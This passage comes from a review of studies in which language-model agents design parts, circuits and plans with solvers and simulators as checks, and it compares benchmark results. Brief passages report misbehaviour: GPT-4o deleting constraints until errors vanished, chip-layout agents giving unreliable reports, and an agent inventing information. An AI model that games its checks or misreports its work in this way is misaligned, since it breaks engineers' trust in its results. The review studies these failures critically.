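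Jones and colleagues gave 36 short descriptions of objects to GPT-4o and ran each ten times. They compared AIDL with OpenSCAD, a widely used language that can't express such relations, and with two reduced versions of AIDL. The picture score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text.

| Language | Runs with a valid program | Average picture score |
|---|---|---|
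| AIDL | 64% | 28.90 |
| AIDL without constraints | 94% | 28.89 |
| AIDL without parts within parts | 77% | 28.64 |
| OpenSCAD | 79% | 27.32 |

Pictures generated from AIDL programs scored higher than those from OpenSCAD programs, even though GPT-4o's training data included OpenSCAD and AIDL was explained only in the prompt. The scores cover only the programs that worked. AIDL's constraints made no difference to its score and greatly increased the number of failed runs.

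The argument for the constraints is that they make designs more precise and easier to edit, which CLIP doesn't measure. When asked to raise a lighthouse's light, the model made the tower taller in the AIDL version and kept the light attached. In the OpenSCAD version, it moved the light up and left it detached from the tower. Jones and colleagues show such examples but do not give a success rate for edits.

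During the repair loop, GPT-4o most often responded to error messages by deleting constraints or parts until the error disappeared, and the system never prompted it to restore them. A valid AIDL drawing therefore comes from a program that runs, and it satisfies the relations that remain in that program. A person still has to judge whether the drawing shows the right object with the right dimensions.

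### MSynth: mechanisms that follow a path

A simulation can measure whether a mechanism moves as intended. In *Controlled Agentic Planning & Reasoning for Mechanism Synthesis*, Gandarela, Rios and colleagues (2025) had agents design flat linkages (systems of rods and joints, like those that drive a windscreen wiper) in which one point must follow a given curve. Their benchmark, MSynth, has six kinds of curve, including circles, parabolas and the outlines of aircraft wings.

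A designer agent writes the linkage as code, and a simulator traces the path. A critic agent reads the result and suggests changes. The loop stops after 20 revisions, or earlier if the distance between the traced and required curves falls to 0.05.

The critic raised the average improvement in distance for all three models, from 30 to 46 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, from 16 to 32 percent for Qwen3 4B and from 4 to 13 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Runs with the critic also had more revisions, about 12 instead of 9 for Llama, so the extra attempts may account for part of the gain.

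Most of the linkage designs were still far from the target, and many did not run in the simulator at all. Across all test conditions, the average distance from the target for Llama's designs was about 1.1 for wing outlines, the easiest shape, and 5.0 for circles.

The main experiments compare versions of the system with one another, not with a conventional linkage optimizer. They also test only the shape of the path, although a real linkage must also carry loads. Gandarela and colleagues call the method exploratory and warn against using it in place of manual engineering design.

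### Z-COPA: letting the solver select the design

In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Dimensional Reduced-Order Model Planning*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2026) leave much more of the search to conventional software. Their system, Z-COPA, designs networks such as water pipes, power lines and the air passages inside a jet engine. It uses zero-dimensional models, which treat each pipe or cavity as a single unit and ignore how the flow varies inside it. These models run quickly enough to test many candidate designs.

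The agents read drawings, look up which variables matter and build a description of the network. An optimizer then approximates the physics with linear formulas and uses integer optimization to find promising combinations of connections and sizes. It improves these by repeatedly combining and varying the best ones. A solver calculates how each candidate would behave, and a run counts as successful only if the solver validates the final design.

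Four of the tests were public benchmarks with known reference results:

| Network | Starting design | Z-COPA | Reference | Gap to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, 33 connection points | 202.68 kW lost | 144.54 kW | 139.55 kW | 3.58% |
| Power, 69 connection points | 222.10 kW lost | 98.93 kW | 98.61 kW | 0.32% |
| Water, Two-Loop | $4.400 million | $0.420 million | $0.419 million | 0.24% |
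| Water, New York Tunnels | $294.156 million | $54.973 million | $54.926 million | 0.09% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize the 90 percent cost reduction on the Two-Loop network, but that figure depends on an expensive starting design. The gap between Z-COPA's results and the known results is a better measure. Z-COPA came close to the known results in all four cases but beat none of them. Its contribution would be to save engineers the work of setting up the problem, but the study did not measure that saving. It compared Z-COPA with agents that ran a standard evolutionary optimizer, but not with the same optimizer set up by an engineer.

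In one of two jet-engine cases, the system removed an unnecessary hole and reduced leakage through a seal by 3.15 percent, but total airflow and pressure unevenness got slightly worse. The design met its constraints in simulation. However, Sun and colleagues warn that the formulas for seals and rotating cavities may be too simple to predict the real engine's behaviour. They plan to correct the formulas with three-dimensional simulations.

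### Circuits and chips: established tools as the gate

Circuit designers already have widely trusted simulators, which can serve as gates with little new work. In *CRAFT*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) gave an agent finished circuit diagrams and asked it to choose the component values, mainly the dimensions of each transistor. The largest of the four circuits is an amplifier with 37 transistors, 53 variables and 20 performance requirements. Another 74 rules keep its transistors in their proper operating range.

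The agent plans the voltages and currents, then uses precomputed tables to look up the transistor widths that would produce them. A tool called DeX uses the same tables to solve the whole circuit, and the agent revises the design until DeX's solution meets the requirements. Finally, HSPICE, an established commercial simulator, tests the design outside the agent's control.

All 20 designs from Claude Opus 5.5 passed, five for each circuit. The older Opus 5 passed 13 times and the smaller Sonnet 5 passed four times. Four conventional optimizers, which used HSPICE directly, found no passing design in 80 runs from scratch. Two of them succeeded in 18 of 32 runs that began near a known solution. However, each run from scratch was limited to 1,000 candidates or fewer, and Park and colleagues note that such methods can need thousands of simulations for one design.

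Opus 5.5 also worked faster with the DeX tables than with HSPICE. On the largest circuit, the median time to a passing design was 28 minutes with DeX and 58 minutes with HSPICE. All ten runs with DeX passed within an hour, compared with six of ten with HSPICE. If runs with either tool were equally likely to pass within an hour, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9 percent of the time.

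*CRAFT* provides evidence from an independent tool, HSPICE. However, the tables approximate the same transistor model that HSPICE uses, so the agreement confirms the agent's calculations but not the model. *CRAFT* also tested the designs in HSPICE only for typical manufacturing conditions at 25 °C, while some chips come out faster or slower than typical and most have to work over a range of temperatures.

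*CRAFT* stops at the circuit diagram. Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, had agents continue to the layout, the drawing from which a factory makes the chip. The gate combined three established checks:

- A design-rule check tests whether the shapes meet the factory's limits on width and spacing.
- A comparison with the circuit diagram tests whether the shapes form the intended circuit.
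- Parasitic extraction calculates the unwanted electrical effects of the wiring, and the simulator tests the circuit again with those effects included.

Agents took four circuit blocks through all three. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed an analog-to-digital converter in 18.9 hours without human intervention. The converter's signal quality was 63.7 decibels against a requirement of 60. People had supplied the specification, a layout guideline and an earlier design with the confidential details removed. Without the earlier design, the layouts were 1.6 to 2.8 times as large.

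The agents' reports were not always reliable. One unsupervised agent laid out a more precise converter in 28.6 minutes, but the design missed its target once the simulation included the wiring. In the supervised runs, a separate verifier therefore repeated the layout checks and recalculated the main results from the simulator's raw output. This guards against false reports but does not check the simulation itself against a different method.

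The final simulation of the converter also left out electrical noise from the converter's own components, and Yoshioka did not test for random differences between transistors designed to be identical. The results are strong evidence that the layouts meet their constraints in simulation, but nobody has yet measured a finished chip.

### DUCTILE: load processing at an aerospace manufacturer

Many engineering tasks consist of moving data between trusted programs. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) tested an agent on such a task at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet-engine components and employs Pradas Gómez. After a design change elsewhere in an engine, engineers had to recheck the strength of the structure behind its turbine. The structure's shape and the method of analysis stayed the same, but the engine's manufacturer had sent new loads.

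The new data differed from earlier deliveries in four ways:

| Change | Likely effect on an ordinary script |
|---|---|
| A different file format | The script can't read the file |
| Imperial units instead of metric | The script runs and gives wrong loads |
| "Left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard" | A later step fails |
| A correction factor of 1.04 for forces in one direction | The script runs and omits the correction |

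The second and fourth changes are the most dangerous because they produce no error message. A script that reads pounds of force as newtons makes every force about 4.4 times too small. A missing 4 percent correction is even harder to notice.

The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, read the company's written procedure, inspected the files and wrote a script to adapt the data. The company's load-processing program did the engineering calculations. Two engineers tried the system. One approved a seven-step plan and checked the finished output, while the other requested one step at a time and inspected each result. Both obtained the same correct load files.

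In a separate test without an engineer, the agent handled all four changes correctly in ten out of ten runs. This version also covered the next two steps, building and running the strength simulation, through a mock connection to the company's computing cluster. An expert at the company had defined the correct results and checked every run by hand. When instructed to stop if the data departed from the procedure, the agent did so in all ten runs.

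Ten successes rule out success rates below about 74 percent at 95 percent confidence. Pradas Gómez and colleagues compare this with aerospace material standards, where demonstrating the equivalent of a 90 percent success rate would take 29 consecutive passes, and meeting the strictest would take the 299 mentioned earlier. They recommend at least ten runs before deployment, and more for critical tasks.

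The clean record also came after much preparation. During development, the agent sometimes fetched the wrong document, followed contradictory instructions or invented information. The researchers corrected the setup, moved to larger models and wrote down steps that experienced engineers knew but had never documented. They did not measure whether the system saved time overall or compare it with an ordinary script.

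Engineers still had to review the plan and the output, and the researchers found that this became harder as trust grew. It was more tempting to accept a result without reading the record when a second agent had already approved it. The researchers suggest planting occasional errors to keep reviewers alert, as airports do by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans, but they have not tested this.

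In the study, the load files agreed with an independent expert's reference. The strength analysis and the company's engineers would still have to establish whether the structure can bear those loads.

### What a successful simulation leaves out

A simulation covers only the specified loads and supports, and small changes to these can greatly alter the result. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026), agents analysed an L-shaped bracket under several assumptions. A stiffer support reduced the peak stress from 1,651 to 799 megapascals, while concentrating the load at the tip instead raised it to 4,153.

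The peak stress occurred at the edge of the fixed region, where the idealized support creates a stress with no physical meaning. A hand calculation of the stress at the bend gave 480 megapascals. A pass/fail check that compared only the peak stress with the metal's strength could therefore reject a sound bracket.

Unstated requirements can also make a design impractical. One of Yoshioka's agents initially produced a clock-generating circuit with an area of 1.50 square millimetres. The final version, designed under an explicit area limit, took up 0.28 square millimetres.

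In *From Prompt to Prototype* (Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 designed a satellite-navigation antenna with an amplifier on a single circuit board in about two hours. The final design met every specification in simulation and passed the manufacturer's rule checks. Before that, an engineer's visual review had found that the agent simulated one junction as a crossing but drew it as a T, and the agent corrected the simulation. Manufacturing also introduces variations in the board's materials and dimensions, which a single simulation of the intended design does not cover even when the drawing is accurate.

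*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) includes a stent, a metal tube that holds an artery open. Its simulation takes about two hours and covers the balloon expanding the stent and the slight recoil afterwards. In use, the stent would then flex with the artery at every heartbeat, more than 30 million times a year. A stent that survives the expansion could still crack from fatigue, which is gradual cracking under repeated loads, including loads too small to break the material when applied once. To check for this, engineers need a separate fatigue calculation based on tests of the material, and they usually test finished stents as well.

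### Evidence from built objects

Physical tests are rare in this literature. *RocketSmith* (2026) describes an agent that designs high-powered rockets, simulates their flights and prepares files for making their parts, including by 3D printing. The user supplies constraints such as the motor and the desired flight. *AgentsCAD* (2026), which discusses *RocketSmith* as related work, reports that four of the agent's rockets have flown, with an altitude accuracy of up to 84 percent compared with the calculations.

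These flights are the strongest kind of evidence in the table above, although four are too few to estimate how often such designs fail. They also show how far a calculation can be from the result, since the calculated altitude was only 84 percent accurate.

*AgentsCAD* also describes printing the redesigned parts. A successful print shows that a machine can make the part, but the part's strength needs a separate test. Heinrichs and colleagues had not yet built or measured their antenna when they published.

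Designers can use a measured error to set a limit in the next specification. If a launch site has a ceiling of 1,000 metres and a rocket might fly 16 percent higher than calculated, the designer can limit the calculated altitude to about 860 metres. The solver will then produce a lower flight, and the gate can check it against the new limit.

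## What has it achieved in planning, scheduling and other operations work?

In operations work, the language model usually writes a specification and a solver computes the plan. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from benchmarks, sets of written problems with known answers. On one industrial benchmark, scores have risen from below 50 percent with GPT-4o to around 80 percent with newer models, partly because the benchmark was corrected. The companies discussed below also describe systems in use, but they mostly report potential savings or technical measures such as accuracy, which do not show whether costs or delays fell.

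### How benchmarks score a specification

The first benchmark of this kind, NL4Opt, came from a 2022 competition. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that NL4Opt's 289 test problems average fewer than six variables and constraints. A typical one is therefore about as large as the workshop problem. Peran and colleagues list a best score of 97.3 percent, which leaves almost no room to tell newer systems apart, so NL4Opt is now mainly of historical interest.

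The usual scoring method ignores the specification itself. A test program runs the model's code, takes the best objective value that the solver finds, and compares it with a reference value. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OptiMind*, count an answer as correct if

|z − z*| / (|z*| + 1) ≤ 10⁻⁶

where z is the value from the model's code and z* is the reference value. For the workshop, z* is 6,800, and even a plan with one chair too few would fail.

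A matching answer does not prove that the specification is right. A workshop specification that omits the limit on machine hours also gives 6,800 and scores as correct, although it would fail in a month with only 350 hours. Solving each problem with several sets of data would expose many such omissions, but NL4Opt and similar benchmarks include the numbers in the problem text, so each problem has only one set.

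Some researchers compare the specifications instead. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026) describes ORGEval, which represents each specification as a graph and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure. This catches the missing machine hours. But comparing structure can reject a correct specification that uses different variables from the reference.

### Errors in the problems and their answer keys

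Reference values can be wrong too. Peran and colleagues report errors in 15 to 54 percent of benchmark annotations, citing the survey by Xiao and colleagues, but the lowest rate in that survey was 8 percent. For the survey, 11 experts checked seven test sets by hand, and at least three of them examined each error. The counts include flawed problem descriptions as well as wrong answers. Some descriptions leave out a constraint, so the objective can grow without limit, and others contain numbers that make the problem unsolvable.

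Zhang and colleagues, a team from Microsoft Research and two universities, had optimization experts review three of the harder sets four times over a month:

| Test set | Faulty, according to Xiao and colleagues | Needing correction or clarification, according to Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MAMO, easy problems | at least 8.1% | not reviewed |
| ReSocratic | at least 16.0% | not reviewed |
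| NLP4LP | at least 21.7% | not reviewed |
| MAMO, complex problems | at least 23.7% | 51% |
| ComplexOR | at least 24.3% | not reviewed |
| NL4Opt | at least 26.4% | not reviewed |
| OptMATH | not reviewed | 41% |
| IndustryOR | at least 54.0% | 50% |

The two reviews roughly agree on IndustryOR but not on MAMO's complex problems. Zhang and colleagues also counted problems that only needed clearer wording, which may explain part of the difference.

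With the same small open model and the same method, accuracy rose from 40–60 percent on the three original test sets to 70–90 percent on the corrected ones, so much of the models' apparent weakness was due to errors in the tests.

However, the corrected problems are also easier in one respect, because the experts supplied missing data and removed ambiguities. A manager's request comes without those corrections. A score on the corrected sets therefore measures how well a model translates a complete description, but reveals little about how it handles an incomplete one, which was the main difficulty in the AgenticTO experiment.

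Faulty answers can also harm training, because they reward a model for reproducing errors. Zhang and colleagues re-solved the 2,700 training problems that accompany IndustryOR, using a larger model and a majority vote over 64 attempts, and got different answers in 602 cases. The new answers may contain errors too, since nobody could check them all by hand.

Some recent papers use only corrected problems. *EvoOptiGraph* (2026) tests on 214 NL4Opt problems instead of the original 289, and *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly filters all its benchmarks. Their scores are not directly comparable with scores on the original sets.

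### Newer results on industrial problems

IndustryOR is a set of 100 problems from fields such as manufacturing, logistics, finance and energy. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) cites a score of 37 percent for an earlier system that used GPT-4o. Xie's own system scored 46 percent with the same model and 75 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

On their corrected version, Zhang and colleagues report 78.5 percent for their own 20-billion-parameter model, which is small enough for a company to run locally. GPT-5 scored 4.7 points higher, but without the hints given to the smaller model. On the corrected versions of the other two sets, the smaller model scored above 90 percent and was 1 to 3 points ahead of GPT-5. Differences of this size amount to only a few problems. Xie's system also can't be ranked against Zhang's from these results, because researchers use versions of IndustryOR with different answer keys.

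The hints are a library of about 200 short reminders. Zhang and colleagues derived them from errors that models often repeat, such as reversing the flows into and out of a warehouse, leaving out a capacity limit, and requiring whole numbers where fractions are allowed.

One test problem is to find the cheapest way to move medicines from regions with a surplus to regions with a shortage. Without hints, the model allowed only direct shipments between the two groups, reasoning that any other shipment would add cost. But a detour through a third region can be cheaper, for example when its two legs cost 3 and 4 and the direct route costs 10. With hints, the original model allowed detours but handled the leftover medicines incorrectly. The version trained on corrected problems got both parts right.

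Using the solver's output to revise the program also helped. One version of Zhang's model solved 73 percent of OptMATH problems on the first attempt and 82 percent when it could revise its program up to four times. In an IndustryOR example, the first plan stored more goods than the warehouse could hold, and the model identified the cause as an inequality it had written backwards. A model can catch a mistake this way only if the resulting plan looks wrong, and the plan from the workshop's reversed table rule did not.

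Xie's system, ORPilot, tries to deal with incomplete requests before it writes any formulas. It asks the user one question at a time, then summarizes the objective, variables and constraints for the user to correct. It then requests the data as tables and calculates whatever is missing, such as the distances between customers when the user has only their coordinates.

If the solver reports that the resulting specification is infeasible, ORPilot returns that message to the model for repair. This helps with coding mistakes, but a real conflict between requirements should go to the user instead.

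Problems with interacting constraints remain harder, as the low scores on RetailOpt-190 showed.

### Larger problems and extra constraints

Most benchmark problems have a fixed size, so they don't show what happens as a business grows. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, generate problems of ten standard kinds at any size. They created ten problems per kind at each size and accepted answers within 0.1 percent of the best value. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code for a solver, its accuracy on three of these kinds was as follows:

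| Problem | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest round trip through a set of cities | 91.7% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Most valuable load within a weight limit | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| Cheapest flow of goods through a network | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding cities alone did little harm when the model used a solver, but the same model reasoning in text without one solved only 2 percent of the large round trips. A likely reason is that the formulas stay almost the same as cities are added. The program loops over a longer list, and the solver handles the extra computation.

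Chen and colleagues then tested what does cause trouble by changing the problems in three ways. More complicated wording had little effect. Neither did adding a constant to the objective, although this is a very mild test because the best plan stays the same. Adding one or two simple constraints, however, reduced accuracy on all three kinds of problem they tested. For the round trip, they closed one road and required exactly one of two others:

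x₀₁ = 0 and x₁₂ + x₂₃ = 1

Here each x is 1 if the trip uses the road between the two numbered cities and 0 otherwise. These constraints add no variables and hardly change the difficulty for the solver. Chen and colleagues suggest that models rely on textbook versions of such problems, which are common in their training data. The result fits what Huang and colleagues found for one-sentence additions to planning problems. A model that scores well on a standard delivery problem may therefore not do as well for a firm with special rules for two of its customers.

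Many industrial problems are also far larger than those in the usual benchmarks. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from MIPLIB-NL, a set of 223 industrial problems with between a thousand and a million variables. Models trained specially for optimization had scored 80 to 95 percent on earlier benchmarks but solved at most 5.5 percent of the MIPLIB-NL problems. About 48 percent of the errors were in the formulation, such as missing constraints. The specialized models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the 5.5 percent is a poor guide to what the largest general-purpose models can do.

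### Problems described in business language

In a typical benchmark problem, the model has to minimize transport costs subject to supply and demand, so the wording almost supplies the mathematical formulation. *Opti-Agent-Bench*, published in July 2026 by Fu and colleagues at Alibaba and Zhejiang University, instead describes each problem as a manager might. The agent has to analyse the problem, write the specification, produce working code and explain the result in a report. The paper gives the number of tasks as nine in one place and twelve in another.

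Each task contains a trap for a model that picks a standard formulation too quickly. In one, a workshop cuts packaging material from rolls as orders arrive. The most important of its four objectives is to meet every deadline, followed by avoiding substitute materials and moving as few rolls as possible between storage and the workshop, with reducing waste last. A model could mistake this for the classic cutting-stock problem, in which all orders are known in advance and the aim is to waste as little material as possible.

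Moving a roll takes 30 minutes and cutting takes almost no time. A morning order is due within 70 minutes, so the workshop can wait up to 40 minutes before fetching its roll. If two more orders for the same material arrive in that time, one roll may serve all three orders. A program that handles each order immediately might fetch three rolls. Fu and colleagues estimate that such programs often move two to three times as many rolls as necessary, even if they cut each roll with little waste.

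The scoring covers the specification (35 percent of the total), the code (40 percent) and the report (25 percent), each on a scale from 0 to 5. Programs perform about 60 percent of the checks, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges the rest. The five models worked within the same agent system and time limit:

| Model | Approximate total score, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.0 |
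| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 | 1.0 or below |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only about 1.65 for the correctness of its specifications. All the models were better at writing code that matched their specification than at getting the specification right, so checking the code against the specification would miss many of their errors. Kimi-K2.5 scored close to zero on whether its code reproduced the results in its report. A check that recomputes every reported figure would catch that failure.

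These scores probably understate what is possible now, because all five models are older than the current leaders. The judge also comes from the same family as the winning model, which may have helped that model.

The scoring rules sometimes require a particular method as well. One task divides a software team into two groups so that as many frequent collaborators as possible end up in different groups. For the 12-person example, a program can try all 4,096 divisions and prove that the best score is 189. That solution earns at most 2 out of 5 for correctness, because the intended method is an advanced approximation suited to larger teams. This is reasonable if the code has to work for a team of 200, but it means that a low score in this benchmark does not always indicate a wrong plan.

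### Right answers that take too long to compute

Two specifications can have the same best plan and still differ greatly in how long the solver needs. Suppose setting up the workshop's machines for tables costs 500, and *y* is 1 if it makes any tables and 0 if not. The agent can connect the two variables in either of these ways:

t ≤ 40y or t ≤ 1,000y

Both allow the same plans, since the sales limit restricts the workshop to 40 tables. But the solver gets its first bound by ignoring the whole-number requirement, so *y* can be a fraction. For 40 tables, the first version forces *y* up to 1, which includes the full set-up cost of 500 and gives an upper bound on profit of 6,300. The second lets *y* fall to 0.04, which includes only 20 of the 500 and gives a bound of 6,780. The looser bound rules out fewer possibilities, so the solver may have to search through many more. The extra search takes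 no noticeable time for the workshop, but it can take hours in a problem with thousands of such variables.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, tested how often models write slow specifications. Their September 2026 benchmark has 561 tasks, each with two correct reference programs. One uses a conventional formulation, and the other uses a technique that experts know to be faster for that type of problem. Eleven models wrote programs for the same data and the same solver, Gurobi. The table gives solving times relative to each reference for four of them, counting only tasks that the model solved correctly:

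| Model | Correct answers | Time relative to conventional program | Time relative to expert program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.7% | 0.58 | 1.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 0.46 | 1.49 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55.8% | 0.66 | 2.03 |

The models' programs took about half to two thirds as long as the conventional ones, but one and a half to two times as long as the experts'. Li and colleagues built every task around a technique that speeds up the solution, so the experts' lead may well be smaller on ordinary problems.

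For each model, the slowest tenth of its correct programs accounted for 68 to 76 percent of the total solving time. In one extreme case, a task about moving departments to other cities, GPT-5.5 used 5,472 yes-or-no variables where the expert used 288, and the solver took about 178 times as long. A firm could therefore save the most time by having an expert review the few programs that run unusually long.

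Having fewer variables and constraints does not reliably make a program faster to solve. Of 735 correct programs that were smaller than the expert version, 449 took longer to solve.

Solving time also matters far less for a question that a manager asks only once than for a delivery plan that a firm recalculates every few minutes. In more than half of the correct runs, the model took longer to write the program than the program took to run.

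A solver status of "optimal" does not guarantee a correct answer. In the study, Gurobi reported that status for 4,602 of the 6,171 programs, and 338 of those (7 percent) had the wrong objective value.

### Salesforce: choosing processor settings with an integer solver

Salesforce, which sells business software, runs more than 8,000 services on Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across many servers. Each program runs in a container that reserves processor capacity. Sharma and Hegde wrote in *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* (June 2026) that 86 percent of the company's containers were using less than a fifth of what they had reserved. Roughly half of the capacity was idle.

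Lowering the reservations is difficult because several files may contain a value for the same service, with rules about which one takes precedence. An engineer can therefore easily change a value that has no effect. Salesforce built an agent to find the right setting and propose a better value.

The first version gave one model the files, the usage data and instructions. Each unfamiliar arrangement of files required more instructions, but the longer prompts did not meaningfully improve reliability. The team then divided the work among several agents, added reviewers and upgraded the models, but the same files and data could still produce a different plan on each run.

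Salesforce therefore moved the decision to an integer solver. A language model now reads the files and describes the settings in a fixed format. The solver chooses the values, weighing unused capacity against the complexity of the configuration. For example, a service that runs in 20 regions could have one shared value, which is simple but wasteful, or 20 separate ones, which fit better but are harder to maintain. Another agent then writes up the chosen change as a proposal for the service's owner to review.

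Sharma and Hegde emphasize that the solver always returns the same answer for the same input. This removes one source of variation, but the answer can still be wrong, because a language model matches each service to the file that controls it. If the match is wrong, the solver will return the same useless change every time.

Salesforce has other safeguards for that. Automatic tests check each change, the owner has to approve it, and the company introduces it in stages. Appajodu and Sharma report in *How AI-Driven Kubernetes Optimization Reclaimed Millions from 47% Idle Capacity* that the agent also changes only the reserved amount, not the upper limit, so a busy service can still use more than it has reserved.

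Despite that title, the April 2026 post gives no amount saved, and the June post calls the savings "potential". Neither post reports how many proposals the owners accepted or how often the agent chose the wrong file. Even the number of accepted proposals would not measure savings, because a lower reservation reduces costs only if the company then runs fewer servers or avoids buying more. The posts do explain well why the company uses a solver and which alternatives it tried first.

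### Supply-chain questions and factory schedules

Microsoft has used OptiGuide, a system that combines a language model with a supply-chain optimizer, in its cloud business. The model translates a planner's question into a change to an existing specification. In the workshop, the owner might ask what would happen if a broken machine left only 350 hours. The model would change 400 to 350, and the solver would compute the new plan. This is a much narrower task than writing the whole specification, so there are fewer ways to get it wrong.

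Peran and colleagues cite a measured accuracy of 93 percent for OptiGuide's answers, but this figure doesn't measure any effect on the supply chain. To show an effect on the business, Microsoft would need to compare shipment costs or the time planners spend on each question, for example, before and after introducing OptiGuide.

The same survey cites a 120-fold increase in routing speed from NVIDIA's cuOpt. That figure measures how much faster the solver calculates routes. It does not show whether the routes became shorter or what the language model contributed.

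Microsoft also describes how a small, specialized model moved from research into factory scheduling. In many factories, the main planning system produces a schedule, and somebody exports it to a spreadsheet and revises it when machines break down, materials arrive late or urgent orders come in. The job-shop test of RAC covered a simpler version of this work, in which all the jobs were known at the start and nothing went wrong. A real factory has to reschedule after each disruption, and a slightly longer schedule may be better if fewer workers have to change what they are doing.

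### Predicting what customers will do

The examples so far mainly involve quantities that a firm can measure, such as hours and capacities. Marketing plans also depend on how people will react. *Business World Model* (Pang and Sayama, 2026) describes a system for such decisions and applies it to a digital subscription company that wants to reduce churn, the share of customers who cancel.

A manager states a goal in ordinary language, such as reducing churn by 2 percent with offers to at most 20,000 subscribers while revenue falls by no more than 0.01 percent. Language-model agents interpret the goal and later explain the results. A separate simulation does all the calculations, using the company's rules, the list of permitted actions and machine-learning models that predict customer behavior. In the case study, the system recommended options that met the churn target within the revenue limit.

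Pang and Sayama call the simulation deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. But the churn and revenue figures depend on learned predictions, which can be wrong, so a revenue constraint in this system applies only to predicted revenue.

A small error can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 20,000 subscribers pay $12 a month, and 80 percent of them would stay without an offer, which would bring in $192,000. The company considers a 10 percent discount for all of them:

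| Subscribers who stay | Monthly revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, without the discount | $192,000 | |
| 90%, as the model predicts | $194,400 | +$2,400 |
| 86%, in reality | $185,760 | −$6,240 |

The discount reduces churn in both cases, but it pays for itself only if at least 88.9 percent stay. A gate that checked predicted revenue against the limit would pass the plan, and running the simulation again would give the same $194,400. Choosing the best of many possible campaigns makes such errors more likely because of the winner's curse described earlier.

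The company can measure the real effect by giving the discount to a random half of the 20,000 subscribers and comparing the two groups. With 10,000 people in each, the 95% interval for the difference in the share who stay would extend about one percentage point either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to distinguish an increase of 6 points from the predicted 10, and the company would risk the discount on only half of the subscribers. Comparing churn before and after the campaign would be less reliable, because a competitor's price change in the same month could also affect how many people cancel.

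## How much of the result comes from the language model?

At Salesforce, a language model reads configuration files and an integer solver chooses the processor settings. Even large savings from these settings would not show that the company needed the model, because an ordinary program that could read the same files might have led the solver to the same settings. The workshop's owner could also enter the machine hours, sales limits and minimum share of tables in a form, and the solver would return 80 chairs and 40 tables without a language model.

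To find out what the model contributes, researchers can run an ablation: they change one part of the system and repeat the same tasks.

| Change | What the comparison measures | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the solver | What the solver adds to the model's own reasoning | The model chooses the numbers of chairs and tables itself |
| Remove the model | What the solver achieves with a fixed input | The solver gets last month's formulas with this month's data |
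| Use a simple parser | Whether reading free text takes a language model | A program searches the owner's email for known phrases |
| Use random proposals | Whether the model's proposals beat chance | A program draws 100 plans and keeps the best one that passes the gate |
| Give a person the same tools | Whether the model saves time or prevents errors | The owner fills in the form |

Random proposals can be a strong baseline. The workshop's sales limits allow 4,141 possible plans, and 1,681 of them (41 percent) meet every constraint. If a program draws 100 plans at random, the best one that passes the gate typically earns about 6,250, or 92 percent of the maximum. A model that needed the same gate to reach a similar profit would have added nothing. Feasible plans are much rarer in most real problems, but checking a plan takes so little computation that a program can often try many thousands.

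Ablations don't show what share of a result comes from each part of the system. If the owner's request arrives as an email, the system needs the language model to write the specification and the solver to prove the plan optimal. Removing either one leaves no proven optimal plan, so each seems to account for the whole result. It is more useful to compare the system with a specific alternative, such as a form that the owner fills in.

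### Without the solver

ConstraintBench, a February 2026 test, gave six models 200 business problems in words, 20 from each of ten fields. The models had to state their decisions directly, in a single reply to each problem. A program checked every constraint and recalculated the objective. Tso and colleagues counted a plan as optimal if it was feasible and its objective was within 0.1 percent of the best value, which Gurobi had proved optimal beforehand.

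GPT-5.2-pro did best, with 65.0 percent of its plans feasible and 30.5 percent optimal. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest figures, 44.5 and 8.5 percent. The averages for all six models differed enormously between fields:

| Field | Feasible | Optimal | Median gap to the optimum, feasible plans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0% | 9.41% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
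| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 34.2% | 1.32% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0% | 9.85% |
| Project planning | 8.3% | 2.5% | 4.35% |

In facility location, the models choose which sites to open and which customers each one serves. They seem to have opened cheap sites and assigned nearby customers to them. The resulting plans usually met the constraints but typically cost 9 percent more than necessary, so a check for feasibility alone would have passed most of them.

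Each model's feasible plans averaged 89 to 96 percent of the optimal value. Tso and colleagues point out that getting this close is often easy once a plan is feasible, and that closing the remaining gap is hard.

The very low score in project planning should be interpreted cautiously. All six models made the same error on nearly every task, giving activities too little time. Tso and colleagues attribute this to a misunderstanding of how durations work. But an unclear task could also lead every model to the same error, for instance if the text doesn't specify whether work from period 3 to period 5 lasts two periods or three. Gurobi confirmed that the formal version of each task had a solution, but this doesn't show that the text conveyed the same constraints.

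Newer models have performed unevenly. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models without tools on 1,132 scheduling problems. GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 55.9 percent of the problems, and the next-best model did so for 29.5 percent. GPT-5.5's rate was 96 to 100 percent on job shops, depending on difficulty, but only 4 percent on the hardest projects with shared resources.

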